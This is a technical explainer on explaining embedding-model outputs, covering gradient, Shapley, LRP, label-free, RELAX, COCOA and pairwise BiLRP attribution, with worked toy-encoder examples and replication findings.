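# Attributing the outputs of embedding models: similarity scores, clusters and anomaly scores

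## What is there to explain when a model outputs an embedding?

An embedding model, or encoder, turns an input such as a sentence, a photograph or a medical scan into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Inputs that the model treats as similar receive embeddings that lie close together, so software can compare millions of documents by comparing their embeddings. Attribution techniques are used to find out what a model's output depends on. They divide one number computed by the model among the features of the input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence. Researchers developed most of these techniques for classifiers, whose outputs have labels such as "dog" or "healthy". The numbers in an embedding have no such labels, so anyone attributing an embedding must first choose which number to divide among the features.

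Embeddings are widely used in current software. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) lists semantic search, topic modelling and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from passages that an embedding search has found. Embeddings are also used for clustering, which groups inputs by their closeness, and for anomaly detection, which looks for inputs that lie far from all the normal examples. Google's Gemini Embedding 2, announced in March 2026 (Choi and Duerig, 2026, *Gemini Embedding 2*), places text, images, video and audio in one shared space and by default describes each input with 3,072 numbers. Many systems can draw on one encoder, so a flaw in its representations can spread to all of them. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) gives this risk as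 a reason to look inside the encoder.

### Encoders and similarity scores

Write $\phi(x)$ for the embedding of an input $x$. The simplest similarity score for two inputs is the dot product of their embeddings, which multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors:

$$\langle \phi(x), \phi(x')\rangle = \sum_m \phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x'), \qquad \cos(x,x') = \frac{\langle \phi(x), \phi(x')\rangle}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(x')\rVert}.$$

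A toy encoder small enough to check by hand makes this concrete. It takes two features and multiplies them by a matrix, $\phi(x) = Wx$, with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = (1,2), \qquad x' = (3,1).$$

The first coordinate of the embedding copies the first feature, and the second coordinate adds the two features together. So $\phi(x) = (1,3)$ and $\phi(x') = (3,4)$, and their dot product is $1\cdot 3 + 3\cdot 4 = 15$. The vectors have lengths $\sqrt{10}$ and 5, which gives a cosine similarity of about 0.95. Doubling $x$ would double the dot product to 30 and leave the cosine unchanged. Opitz and colleagues note that the two scores correlate strongly in practice, but only an explanation of the dot product has to account for the length of the vectors.

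Real encoders are deep neural networks. A text encoder splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through many nonlinear layers and usually ends by pooling the token vectors, for instance by averaging, so that a long document and a short query both produce vectors of the same size. A model that embeds two inputs separately and then scores their similarity is a dual encoder. If both inputs pass through the same network, it is a Siamese encoder. The two networks can also differ. For example, the vision-language encoders in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) have one network for image patches and another for text tokens, and both output vectors in the same space.

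Most modern text encoders get their geometry from contrastive training, which *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls the dominant recipe. Training pulls matched pairs together, such as a question and its answer or a picture and its caption, and pushes mismatched pairs apart. The mismatched examples, or negatives, usually cost nothing to collect, since the other items in the same training batch will do, as *Multimodal Data Curation Through Ranked Retrieval* (2026) describes. For a query $q$ with match $p$ and negatives $n$, a common form of the loss is

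$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,p)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,p)/\tau} + \sum_n e^{s(q,n)/\tau}},$$

where $s$ is the similarity score and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in it. *Hierarchical Embedding Fusion for Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2026) uses this loss with cosine similarity and $\tau = 0.07$. At that temperature, a match that leads a negative by only 0.1 in cosine similarity already outweighs it about four to one.

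### Attribution on a classifier

A classifier computes a score for every class. Once the user has picked a class, its score is a function $f$ that takes $d$ features and returns one number. An attribution method splits that number into scores $R_1, \dots, R_d$, one for each feature. $R_i$ is negative if feature $i$ counted against the class.

Contributions need something to be measured against. The reference input $\bar{x}$, which many papers call a baseline, is a neutral input that stands for the absence of information, perhaps a vector of zeros or a blurred copy of the image. An attribution has the property of completeness if its scores add up to the difference the input makes,

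$$\sum_i R_i = f(x) - f(\bar{x}),$$

or, more loosely, to $f(x)$ up to a stated constant. Some papers call this conservation or efficiency. It guarantees that the scores account for the whole output, though it leaves open whether each feature got the right share.

We can define a class score on the toy encoder's output as the first coordinate plus twice the second. For $x = (1,2)$, the score is $1 + 2\cdot 3 = 7$. In terms of the input features, the score is $f(x) = 3x_1 + 2x_2$.

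*Gradient times input* is the cheapest of the general tools. The gradient measures how fast the score changes when a feature changes a little, and the method multiplies this by the feature's value:

$$R_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

Here the gradients are 3 and 2, so the features receive attributions of 3 and 4, which add up to 7. In a nonlinear model, the gradient describes the model's behaviour only very close to $x$. A feature that has already raised the score to a plateau can therefore get an attribution near zero, however much it raised the score.

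*Integrated gradients* deals with the plateau by collecting the gradient along the whole straight line from the reference input to the actual one:

$$R_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar{x} + t(x-\bar{x})\big)\,dt.$$

Each small step along the line changes $f$ by the gradient times the step, summed over all features. These changes add up to the total change from $f(\bar{x})$ to $f(x)$, which is why the method satisfies completeness. In practice, a sum replaces the integral, typically with 20 to 300 steps according to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026).

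*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) uses the structure of the network. It starts from the output and passes it backwards, layer by layer, and at each layer divides what a neuron holds among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each put in. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, give a rule equivalent to

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{i} z_{ik}}\,R_k, \qquad z_{jk} = a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^{+}).$$

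Here $z_{jk}$ is what neuron $j$ in the lower layer contributes to neuron $k$ above it, $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $w_{jk}$ is its weight towards neuron $k$, and $w_{jk}^{+}$ is that weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The setting $\gamma \ge 0$ controls how much extra weight positive contributions get. In the toy classifier, the first coordinate contributes 1 to the output of 7 and the second contributes 6. The first coordinate passes its 1 to $x_1$. The second has the value 3, of which $x_1$ supplied 1 and $x_2$ supplied 2, so its 6 splits into 2 and 4. The features again end up with 3 and 4. The contributions add up to the same total in every layer as long as the network has no bias terms, the constants that neurons add to their inputs. LRP is attractive for deep networks because their raw gradients are noisy. Samek and colleagues fed an image classifier consecutive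 video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, and the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much more quickly than the score.

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they share out the winnings of a team among its players. The features are the players. For any subset $S$ of them, let $v(S)$ be the output when the features in $S$ keep their values and the rest take those of the reference input, an operation called masking. The score of feature $i$ is its average effect on joining, over all orders in which the features could arrive:

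$$R_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

This requires only the ability to run the model, not gradients or access to the network's layers. But $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact computation at around 20 features. With more features, software has to sample subsets.

In the toy classifier, the Shapley values with a reference of zeros are also 3 and 4. Samek and colleagues show that all these tools agree on linear models without a constant term when the reference input is zeros. The tools can disagree when a model multiplies its features. Sarpong and Commey take $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$, where the output is 1. Gradient times input gives each feature 1, so the total is twice the output. Integrated gradients and Shapley values, measured from $(0,0)$, give each feature one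 half. Measured from $(1,0)$ instead, integrated gradients gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, since only the second has changed. Neither of the last two answers is wrong, because they compare the input with different references. Similarity scores multiply one embedding by another, so they have the same problem.

### The missing label

All four tools begin with a function that returns one number. In a classifier, this is the score for the chosen label. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, give the example of an idealised prostate cancer model with two outputs, the probability of death with treatment and without it. A doctor can ask which features raised either probability, or can subtract one from the other and ask about the effect of the treatment. The axes of an embedding do not correspond to quantities the user knows, so there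 is no obvious axis to pick or way to combine them.

It would be possible to attribute every coordinate in turn, 3,072 times over for a default Gemini embedding. The sheer number of heatmaps is the lesser objection. The coordinates are also, to a large extent, arbitrary. Suppose someone rotates all the toy embeddings with the matrix

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

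The rotation turns $(1,3)$ into $(3,1)$ and $(3,4)$ into $(5,0)$, and the dot product is still 15. Before the rotation, the first coordinate contributed 3 of the 15 and the second 12; afterwards, the first contributes all 15. The attribution of the first coordinate of $\phi(x)$ to the input also changes. That coordinate used to depend on $x_1$ alone, with scores of 1 and 0, and now the scores are 1.4 and 1.6. Adding the coordinates together doesn't avoid the problem, because the sum for $x'$ drops from 7 to 5.

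The same holds in any number of dimensions. An orthogonal transformation (a rotation, a reflection or a reordering of the axes) leaves every dot product, length and distance unchanged, so a search engine that ranks by similarity would return identical results from the original and the transformed encoder. Crabbé and van der Schaar would expect the explanations to stay the same too. Training does little to determine which of the two encoders we get, since the contrastive loss above depends on the embeddings only through their similarities and is therefore the same for both.

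This argument shows only that similarity scores do not fix the axes, not that coordinates never mean anything. A final layer that cuts off negative values can favour some axes over others. Gemini Embedding 2 uses Matryoshka training, which nests information so that a user can shorten the vector to 1,536 or 768 numbers. A rotation that mixed the kept numbers with the discarded ones would change the similarities between shortened vectors. The coordinates within each part can still rotate among themselves without changing these similarities, and none of them has a label.

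Another response is to build encoders whose coordinates do have meanings. Opitz and colleagues describe text embeddings in which each coordinate gives the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text is about sports. These embeddings do not yet seem to perform as well as ordinary ones, probably because good general questions are hard to find. For images, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* that attaching concepts to coordinates requires concept labels for every training example, which is rarely practical. Building a new encoder also doesn't help explain one that is already in use.

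### Numbers that can stand in for a label

The alternative is to leave the encoder alone and compute a single meaningful number from its output. Lin and colleagues call the function that does this the explanation target function. The main candidates are these, with $\tilde{x}$ for an altered version of the input:

| Number to explain | Typical form | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to itself | $\langle \phi(x), \phi(\tilde{x})\rangle$, with $\phi(x)$ held fixed | Which features keep the embedding where it is? |
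| Similarity to another input | $\langle \phi(x), \phi(x')\rangle$, or the cosine | What makes these two inputs alike for the encoder? |
| Similarity to a set of inputs | average similarity to the set | What makes the input resemble this group? |
| Evidence for a cluster $c$ | $\log \dfrac{P(c \mid x)}{1 - P(c \mid x)}$ | Why this cluster and not another? |
| Anomaly score | soft minimum over $j$ of $\lVert x - u_j\rVert^2$ | What sets the input apart from the normal examples $u_j$? |

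The natural choice for explaining an embedding on its own is its similarity to itself, because this needs no second input. Lin and colleagues object that explaining this score cannot answer questions people actually have, such as why a picture resembles pictures of dogs. They instead explain the input's similarity to a chosen set of inputs, usually after subtracting its similarity to a contrasting set.

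With two inputs, an attribution can score single features or pairs of features. If $x'$ stays fixed, the similarity is an ordinary function of $x$, and any of the tools above can produce a first-order attribution, with one score per feature. *Is Reasoning Always Useful?* (2026) does this for an encoder that writes out reasoning before it embeds a query. It applies integrated gradients to the reasoning tokens, with the embedding of a padding token as the reference input, once for the query's similarity to the right candidate and once for its similarity to a tempting wrong one. The difference between a token's two scores indicates which similarity it contributes to more. A word in the query may matter only because of one particular word in the document, and a first-order attribution does not show this. For this reason, Opitz and colleagues hold that first-order methods do not suffice for similarity.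 A pair attribution, also called second-order, gives a score to each pair of features, usually one from each input.

Cluster assignments and anomaly scores often come from algorithms that are not neural networks. LRP can explain these outputs only after neuralization, which rewrites the algorithm as a neural network that computes the same output. Evidence for a cluster is measured relative to other clusters, which can reverse the sign of a feature's contribution. Samek and colleagues show this effect in an image classifier, where a locomotive in the picture raises the raw score for "passenger car" but lowers the log-odds of that class against all others.

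The anomaly score in the table is a smooth approximation of the squared distance to the nearest normal example. Kauffmann and colleagues compute it directly on pixels, but the same formula works on embeddings. Unlike a similarity score, it grows with the differences between inputs. For example, a pixel with the value 5 in both of two images adds 25 to their dot product but nothing to the squared distance between them.

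## Which input features shaped a single embedding?

The label-free method of Crabbé and van der Schaar explains an embedding through its similarity to itself. It freezes the embedding $\phi(x)$ and compares it with the embedding of a variable input $z$:

$$g(z) = \langle \phi(x), \phi(z)\rangle .$$

An attribution tool can then explain $g$ at $z = x$. The tool has to be linear, meaning that its scores for a weighted sum of functions are the same weighted sum of its scores for each function. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values all meet this condition.

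### Similarity to itself

A user can explain every class of a classifier, instead of just one, and weight each map of attribution scores by the probability of its class. If the attribution method is linear, this takes a single run, because the weighted sum of the maps equals the map for the weighted sum of the outputs. Crabbé and van der Schaar adapt this idea to embeddings. An embedding has no class probabilities, so they use the values of its coordinates as the weights, so that more active coordinates contribute more and a coordinate at zero contributes nothing.

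In the toy encoder, $x = (1,2)$ has the embedding $(1,3)$. Gradient times input gives the features scores of 1 and 0 for the first coordinate, and 1 and 2 for the second. Weighting these by 1 and 3 and adding them up gives 4 and 6. The direct route gives the same result:

$$g(z) = 1\cdot z_1 + 3\,(z_1 + z_2) = 4z_1 + 3z_2,$$

which at $z = (1,2)$ splits into 4 and 6. The total of 10 is the squared length of the embedding, $1^2 + 3^2$. This follows from completeness. If the tool's scores add up to $g(x) - g(\bar{x})$, then

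$$\sum_i R_i = \lVert \phi(x)\rVert^2 - \langle \phi(x), \phi(\bar{x})\rangle .$$

The second term is the constant, and it depends on the reference input. With a reference of zeros, it is 0 here. With the reference $(1,0)$, whose embedding is $(1,1)$, it is 4, and integrated gradients gives the features attributions of 0 and 6.

One copy of the embedding must stay fixed. If both varied, the function would be $\lVert\phi(z)\rVert^2$, and gradient times input would return 8 and 12, which sum to twice the right total.

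The method also doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The rotation in the previous section turned $(1,3)$ into $(3,1)$ and changed the attribution of every coordinate, but it leaves $g = 4z_1 + 3z_2$ unchanged. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that no orthogonal transformation changes $g$. They also checked that masking the highest-scoring features moves the embedding further than masking random ones.

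One objection is that a feature can earn a high score just by making the embedding longer. Cosine similarity ignores length, but the simplest gradient methods fail when an input is compared with itself, because the similarity is then 1, the maximum, and the gradient is zero for every feature. *HiLRP* (2026), a version of LRP for transformer image encoders, instead explains the cosine similarity between an image and its mirror image. Scaling either embedding leaves this cosine unchanged, which would force the scores to add up to zero, so the method treats the lengths in the denominator as constants. Doing the same in the toy example gives scores of 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 1. With mirror images, the scores show which pixels support the encoder's tendency to give both views similar embeddings, a tendency that self-supervised training often rewards.

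### The training inputs behind an embedding

Crabbé and van der Schaar also adapt two kinds of method to score training examples by their importance for a new input's embedding.

Loss-based methods estimate how much the loss on $x$ would rise if training had left out the example $x^n$. Retraining the model once per example would cost too much, so influence functions approximate the result from derivatives:

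$$c^n(x) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_\theta L(x,\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x^n,\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $N$ is the number of training examples and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive score means the example helped. Many encoders come from autoencoders, which compress an input into an embedding and rebuild the input from it with a second network, the decoder. Users usually discard the decoder after training, so Crabbé and van der Schaar take derivatives only with respect to the encoder's weights.

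This formula requires a separate loss $L(x,\theta)$ for each input, which a contrastive loss does not provide. A training image can appear as a query, match and negative for many other images, so there is no single term to remove for that image. Crabbé and van der Schaar see no obvious way to extend loss-based scores to this case.

Representation-based methods use embeddings rather than the loss. One gives weight to the training examples whose embeddings are nearest to $\phi(x)$. Another, SimplEx, finds the weighted average of training embeddings closest to $\phi(x)$, using nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Suppose the toy encoder's training inputs are $(0,4)$, $(2,0)$ and $(6,0)$, with embeddings $(0,4)$, $(2,2)$ and $(6,6)$. The embedding $(1,3)$ is halfway between the first two, so the SimplEx weights are one half, one half and zero.

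These methods work for contrastive encoders, and rotating the embeddings does not change their results. In most of Crabbé and van der Schaar's tests, the training examples these methods ranked highest shared the new input's class more often than those picked by loss-based methods. These methods also take little compute, whereas computing influence functions for 1,000 time series took 18 hours in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of "Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models"* (Pariza, Pal and colleagues, 2023), which repeated Crabbé and van der Schaar's experiments. But a training example's closeness to the new input is weak evidence that it shaped the embedding, because an image that was never in the training set would receive the same weight if its embedding were equally close.

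*Where Did Your Model Learn That?* (Harilal, Rege and colleagues, 2024) returns to influence functions, but replaces the contrastive loss in the gradients with the cosine distance between the embeddings of an image and a noisy copy of it. This distance depends on a single image, so the formula applies again. The score measures how much an image affects the stability of its own embedding. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the five least influential automobiles for one encoder, BYOL, were all duplicates of the same car, as one would expect, since removing one copy leaves the others in place. For another encoder, SimCLR, two of the five were duplicates. The scores were also consistent between separate training runs, with correlations above 0.96.

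However, both gradients in this score come from the same image, so the score cannot show which training images shaped the embedding of a new one. Its gradients also leave out an image's role as a negative for others. Harilal and colleagues leave influence on other inputs to future work. *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation* (2025) describes the trained encoder by a kernel, a similarity function built from the network's gradients, and uses it to compute the influence of selected training examples, called landmarks. It can then trace a new input's embedding back to the landmarks that influenced it most.

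### Single units and different training tasks

The label-free method combines all coordinates. This loses nothing if individual coordinates have no meaning, but some encoders, such as disentangled variational autoencoders, are trained so that each coordinate, or unit, tracks one property that varies in the data, like the position or size of a shape. Crabbé and van der Schaar used these autoencoders to challenge their own method by testing whether a map for each unit would show which property the unit tracks.

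They trained two types of these autoencoders on MNIST (handwritten digits) and dSprites (simple generated shapes). The encoders had three units for MNIST and six for dSprites. The setting $\beta$ controlled how strongly training pushed the units to encode different information. To map which pixels affected each unit, they used Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients at random points between the input and a set of reference inputs.

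The maps were hard to read even for the encoders whose units overlapped least. One unit responded to one image but not to a similar one. Another highlighted the inside of a square in one image and the edges of a square in the next. Several units often highlighted the same region. As $\beta$ rose to strengthen disentanglement, the correlation between different units' maps barely fell on MNIST (Spearman's rank correlation with $\beta$ of −0.15) and increased on dSprites (0.43).

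Crabbé and van der Schaar's explanation is that a shape's position and size are both visible at its edges, so two units can track different properties using the same pixels. A map shows which pixels a unit uses, but that may not be enough to tell which property it tracks.

Replications support the result, with some qualifications. Langezaal, Belleman and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, found that the correlations rose with $\beta$ in three of four cases. But their plots looked quite different from the originals, and the values varied so widely that the team warned against drawing specific conclusions. The original researchers told them that these autoencoders are very unstable in training. Pariza and colleagues reproduced the result, then added a training penalty for maps in which neighbouring pixels have very different scores. With this penalty,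 the correlation between unit maps on MNIST clearly fell as $\beta$ rose. Training can therefore make the maps of disentangled units more distinct, but only if the training objective includes the maps.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also used the label-free scores to compare encoders trained for different tasks. On MNIST, they trained one autoencoder to reconstruct digits, one to remove noise and one to fill in missing parts, and they took a fourth encoder from a digit classifier. If the four encoders used the same features, their feature-importance maps for a given image should look alike. The correlations between maps were 0.31 to 0.44, which they compare to the agreement between two people's eye fixations on the same picture. The correlations between importance scores for training examples were only 0.06 to 0.12. Pariza and colleagues found nearly the same values, 0.32 to 0.44 for the maps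 and 0.06 to 0.13 for the examples.

These numbers suggest that the encoders are not interchangeable. Chance differences in training could account for part of the gap, so the numbers would be easier to interpret alongside the correlation between two encoders trained for the same task from different starting weights.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also concluded that classification was not a special case for feature importance, because the classifier's maps resembled the autoencoders' maps about as much as the autoencoders' maps resembled each other. This result seems to depend on the attribution tool. When Langezaal and colleagues used integrated gradients instead of Gradient SHAP, the correlations between maps were 0.43 to 0.47 for the three pairs of autoencoders and 0.35 to 0.42 for the three pairs that included the classifier. The standard deviations reached 0.07, so the difference could be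 noise.

### Masking the input thousands of times

Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, explain an embedding without using gradients. Their method hides random parts of an image and measures how similar the embedding remains to the original. The score of pixel $i$ is

$$R_i = \mathbb{E}_M\big[\cos(x,\, x\odot M)\; M_i\big],$$

where the mask $M$ has a value between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible) for each pixel, $\odot$ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel, and $\mathbb{E}_M$ is the average over random masks. A pixel scores highly if the embedding tends to stay close to the original when that pixel is visible. To hide whole regions instead of scattered pixels, the method draws random 7-by-7 grids of zeros and ones and enlarges them smoothly to the size of the image.

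With two features and masks of zeros and ones, the toy encoder has four equally likely masks. If only the first feature is visible, the embedding is $(1,1)$ and its cosine similarity to $(1,3)$ is 0.894. If only the second is visible, the embedding is $(0,2)$ and the similarity is 0.949. With both visible it is 1, and the mask that hides everything adds nothing to either score. This gives

$$R_1 = \frac{0.894 + 1}{4} \approx 0.474, \qquad R_2 = \frac{0.949 + 1}{4} \approx 0.487.$$

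The two features get almost equal scores, whereas the label-free method gave them 4 and 6. This is because each feature alone points the embedding in roughly the same direction as the full input does, and cosine similarity ignores the embedding's length. RELAX scores do not satisfy completeness either. Even a pixel with no effect on the embedding gets a positive score if the average similarity is positive, because the method multiplies that similarity by the pixel's visibility, so only the differences between scores in the same map are informative.

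Wickstrøm and colleagues use 3,000 masks per image, and state that this keeps the error of a score below 0.01 with 99% probability. Their own formula gives a weaker guarantee. To keep the error below $t$ with probability $1-\delta$, it requires

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

masks, which comes to about 26,500 for an error of 0.01. With 3,000 masks the guaranteed error is about 0.03. The actual error may well be smaller, since the formula covers the worst case, but small differences between pixels deserve caution.

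RELAX also estimates the uncertainty of each score from how much the similarity varies across the masks that leave the pixel visible. A variant called U-RELAX sets a pixel's score to zero if its uncertainty is above a threshold, such as the median for the image. In one photograph, this removed a bird in the background from the map and left the bird in the foreground. The filter raised a measure of faithfulness from 18.3 to 23.6 for an encoder trained with labels and from 20.2 to 22.9 for SimCLR, but lowered it from 21.3 to 18.3 for SwAV, an encoder trained by clustering.

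In a small user study, 13 people chose their preferred explanation for each of ten images. RELAX received 79 of the 130 votes and U-RELAX received 29. The votes measure how sensible the maps looked to people, not how faithful they were. Most of the competing maps came from averaging the gradients of all coordinates with equal weight, which gives a different result if the embeddings are rotated. The study therefore did not compare RELAX with the label-free method.

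A pixel's importance score can vary a lot and still be clearly high. *REPEAT* (Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two pixels that both score 5.6, one with a spread of 0.1 and the other with a spread of 1.2. If any score above 2 counts as important, we can be confident that both pixels are important. REPEAT therefore computes ten RELAX maps and checks whether each pixel scores above the average of each map. If $p$ is the probability that a pixel is important, its uncertainty is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p = 1/2$.

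The final formula partly undoes this idea. To rank the important pixels, REPEAT multiplies each yes-or-no result by the pixel's score as a fraction of the map's highest score, and uses the average as $p$. A pixel that passes the threshold in all ten maps with half the maximum score gets $p = 0.5$ and therefore the highest possible uncertainty, although all ten maps agree that it is important.

### Choosing what to compare with

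The label-free method and RELAX both compare an input with itself. Lin and colleagues let the user choose the comparison. Their method, contrastive corpus attribution (COCOA), takes a set of inputs $C$, called the corpus, and a contrasting set $F$, called the foil. It explains the difference between the input's average similarities to the two sets:

$$g(z) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\cos(z,c) \;-\; \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{v\in F}\cos(z,v).$$

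A high score means a feature makes the input more like the corpus relative to the foil. Geometrically, the formula averages the directions of the corpus embeddings, subtracts the average direction of the foil embeddings, and measures how far the input's embedding points along the result. Any of the usual attribution tools can then explain $g$.

The toy encoder shows how much the comparison matters. The input is $x = (1,2)$ throughout, the corpus is the single input $(3,1)$, and the scores are gradient times input with the length of the input's embedding held constant:

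| Comparison | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With itself | 0.400 | 0.600 | 1.000 |
| With the corpus | 0.443 | 0.506 | 0.949 |
| With the corpus rather than $(0,1)$ | 0.126 | −0.126 | 0.000 |
| With the corpus rather than $(1,0)$ | −0.004 | 0.059 | 0.054 |

In the third row, the input is equally similar to the corpus and the foil. The first feature makes it more like the corpus and the second makes it more like the foil. With the other foil, the second feature accounts for all of the difference in favour of the corpus, and the first counts very slightly against the corpus. The encoder and the input are the same in every row, but the attributions answer different questions, so none of them corrects the others.

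This also matters in trained encoders. Lin and colleagues started from blurred images and restored the highest-scoring pixels first, while a classifier working on the embeddings estimated the probability of the corpus class. In one experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs, with scores computed by random masking, the average probability was 0.663 with COCOA and 0.630 with self-similarity when the image belonged to the same class as the corpus. But the features that preserve an image's own embedding are a poor guide to what makes it resemble images of another class. When the corpus came from a different class, the average was 0.107 with COCOA and only 0.039 with self-similarity, which is worse than the 0.070 from restoring pixels in random order.

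A single corpus example can be enough, and Lin and colleagues found that using more than 20 made little difference. They usually used 1,500 random training images as the foil, so the comparison is with images in general. They used this setup to study how SimCLR treats altered images, with the original image as the corpus. For a photograph of a spaniel, the dog's face scored highly in the original and in every altered version that the classifier still labelled correctly. When they rotated the image by 90 degrees, which SimCLR's training had not included, the classifier labelled it a llama and the high scores moved to the dog's body.

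The corpus can also be text if the encoder places text and images in the same space. With CLIP, a dual encoder trained on images and their captions, Lin and colleagues used one caption as the corpus and another as the foil. In a picture of a bee on a flower, this let them find the parts that looked more like a bee than a flower, or the reverse. The high scores fell on the right object each time. The self-similarity maps were harder to interpret. In a landscape, for example, both the mountain and the clouds had a mix of high and low scores.

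Lin and colleagues note that COCOA cannot explain similarity to a corpus about which the encoder has learned nothing. The attribution tool will still return scores in this case, and its maps will not show the problem, so the user needs to check separately that the embeddings contain the relevant information.

Sometimes there is no obvious neutral input to compare against. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) studies encoders that turn a latitude and longitude into an embedding, and maps which parts of an image match the embedding of its location. The technique it adapts from CLIP uses an empty caption to estimate noise, but every pair of coordinates is a real place. The study uses the north pole instead, because the training data of most location encoders include few or no examples from there.

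## How does relevance propagation trace a similarity score to pairs of features?

For a linear encoder, a similarity score splits exactly into pairs of features, one from each input. Write $W_{:,i}$ for column $i$ of the encoder's matrix, which is the direction in which feature $i$ moves the embedding. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, start from the identity

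$$\langle Wx, Wx'\rangle = \sum_{i,i'} \langle W_{:,i}, W_{:,i'}\rangle\, x_i\, x'_{i'} .$$

A pair scores highly if both features have large values and move the embedding in similar directions. In the toy encoder, the columns are $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$. For $x = (1,2)$ and $x' = (3,1)$, the dot product of 15 divides as follows:

| | $x'_1 = 3$ | $x'_2 = 1$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 1$ | 6 | 1 | 7 |
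| $x_2 = 2$ | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Sum | 12 | 3 | 15 |

A first-order attribution for $x$ returns only the row sums, 7 and 8, which don't show that the first feature of $x'$ takes part in 12 of the 15. A second attribution for $x'$ would show the 12, but not how it divides between the features of $x$. Pair scores of 4, 3, 8 and 0 would give the same row and column sums.

Rotating the embeddings does not change the table, because the pair scores depend on the columns of $W$ only through their dot products.

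### Extending the idea to nonlinear encoders

A Taylor expansion approximates a function around a reference point by adding up the effects of moving each variable away from that point, then of moving two variables together, and so on. For a similarity score, the terms that combine a feature of $x$ with a feature of $x'$ are the pair attribution. The difficulty is finding a reference point where these terms account for the whole score.

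Eberle and colleagues solve this for encoders in which scaling the input scales the embedding by the same factor, so that $\phi(tx) = t\,\phi(x)$ for any positive $t$. Networks of ReLU neurons, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise, behave this way if they have no biases. The reference point is a pair of inputs shrunk almost to zero. There the similarity is almost zero, and so are the single-feature terms, since each multiplies a gradient by the other input's tiny embedding. This leaves

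$$R_{ii'} = x_i\,x'_{i'}\,\frac{\partial^2 \langle\phi(x),\phi(x')\rangle}{\partial x_i\,\partial x'_{i'}} = \sum_m \Big(x_i \frac{\partial \phi_m}{\partial x_i}(x)\Big)\Big(x'_{i'} \frac{\partial \phi_m}{\partial x'_{i'}}(x')\Big).$$

The method is called Hessian times product; the Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives. The right-hand side shows how to compute the scores without second derivatives: run gradient times input on each embedding coordinate, once for $x$ and once for $x'$, and multiply the results. For encoders with the scaling property, the pair scores add up to the similarity.

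But the method relies on the gradients of deep networks, which are noisy and tend to become more erratic with each added layer, an effect known as gradient shattering. Each pair score multiplies two of these gradients, so it is affected by the noise in both.

### Passing relevance between pairs of neurons

Eberle and colleagues instead propose BiLRP, which extends layer-wise relevance propagation to pairs of features. It starts from the dot product, $\sum_m \phi_m(x)\phi_m(x')$. BiLRP assigns the relevance $\phi_m(x)\phi_m(x')$ to each pair of output neurons with the same index $m$, one from each branch of the encoder, and zero to every other pair.

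Now take a neuron $k$ in the branch for $x$ and a neuron $k'$ in the branch for $x'$, which together hold the relevance $R_{kk'}$. BiLRP treats this relevance as proportional to the product of the two activations:

$$R_{kk'} \approx \Big(\sum_j a_j w_{jk}\Big)^{+}\Big(\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k'}\Big)^{+} c_{kk'} ,$$

where the superscript $+$ replaces negative values by zero and $c_{kk'}$ is roughly constant. It then makes a small Taylor expansion for this layer alone. The reference point is where both sums have just fallen to zero. The constant term is therefore zero, and so is every term for a single neuron, because it still contains the other branch's sum. All the relevance goes to pairs of neurons in the layer below:

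$$R_{jj'} = \sum_{k,k'} \frac{a_j a_{j'}\,\rho(w_{jk})\,\rho(w_{j'k'})}{\sum_{j,j'} a_j a_{j'}\,\rho(w_{jk})\,\rho(w_{j'k'})}\,R_{kk'}, \qquad \rho(w) = w + \gamma w^{+}.$$

A pair of neurons receives relevance if both are active and together they contribute to a relevant pair in the layer above. Repeating this step layer by layer assigns relevance to pairs of input features. Since the fractions for each $(k,k')$ add up to 1, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and the final scores sum to the similarity. As with ordinary LRP, this holds exactly only without biases, so the sum is approximate for most pretrained networks.

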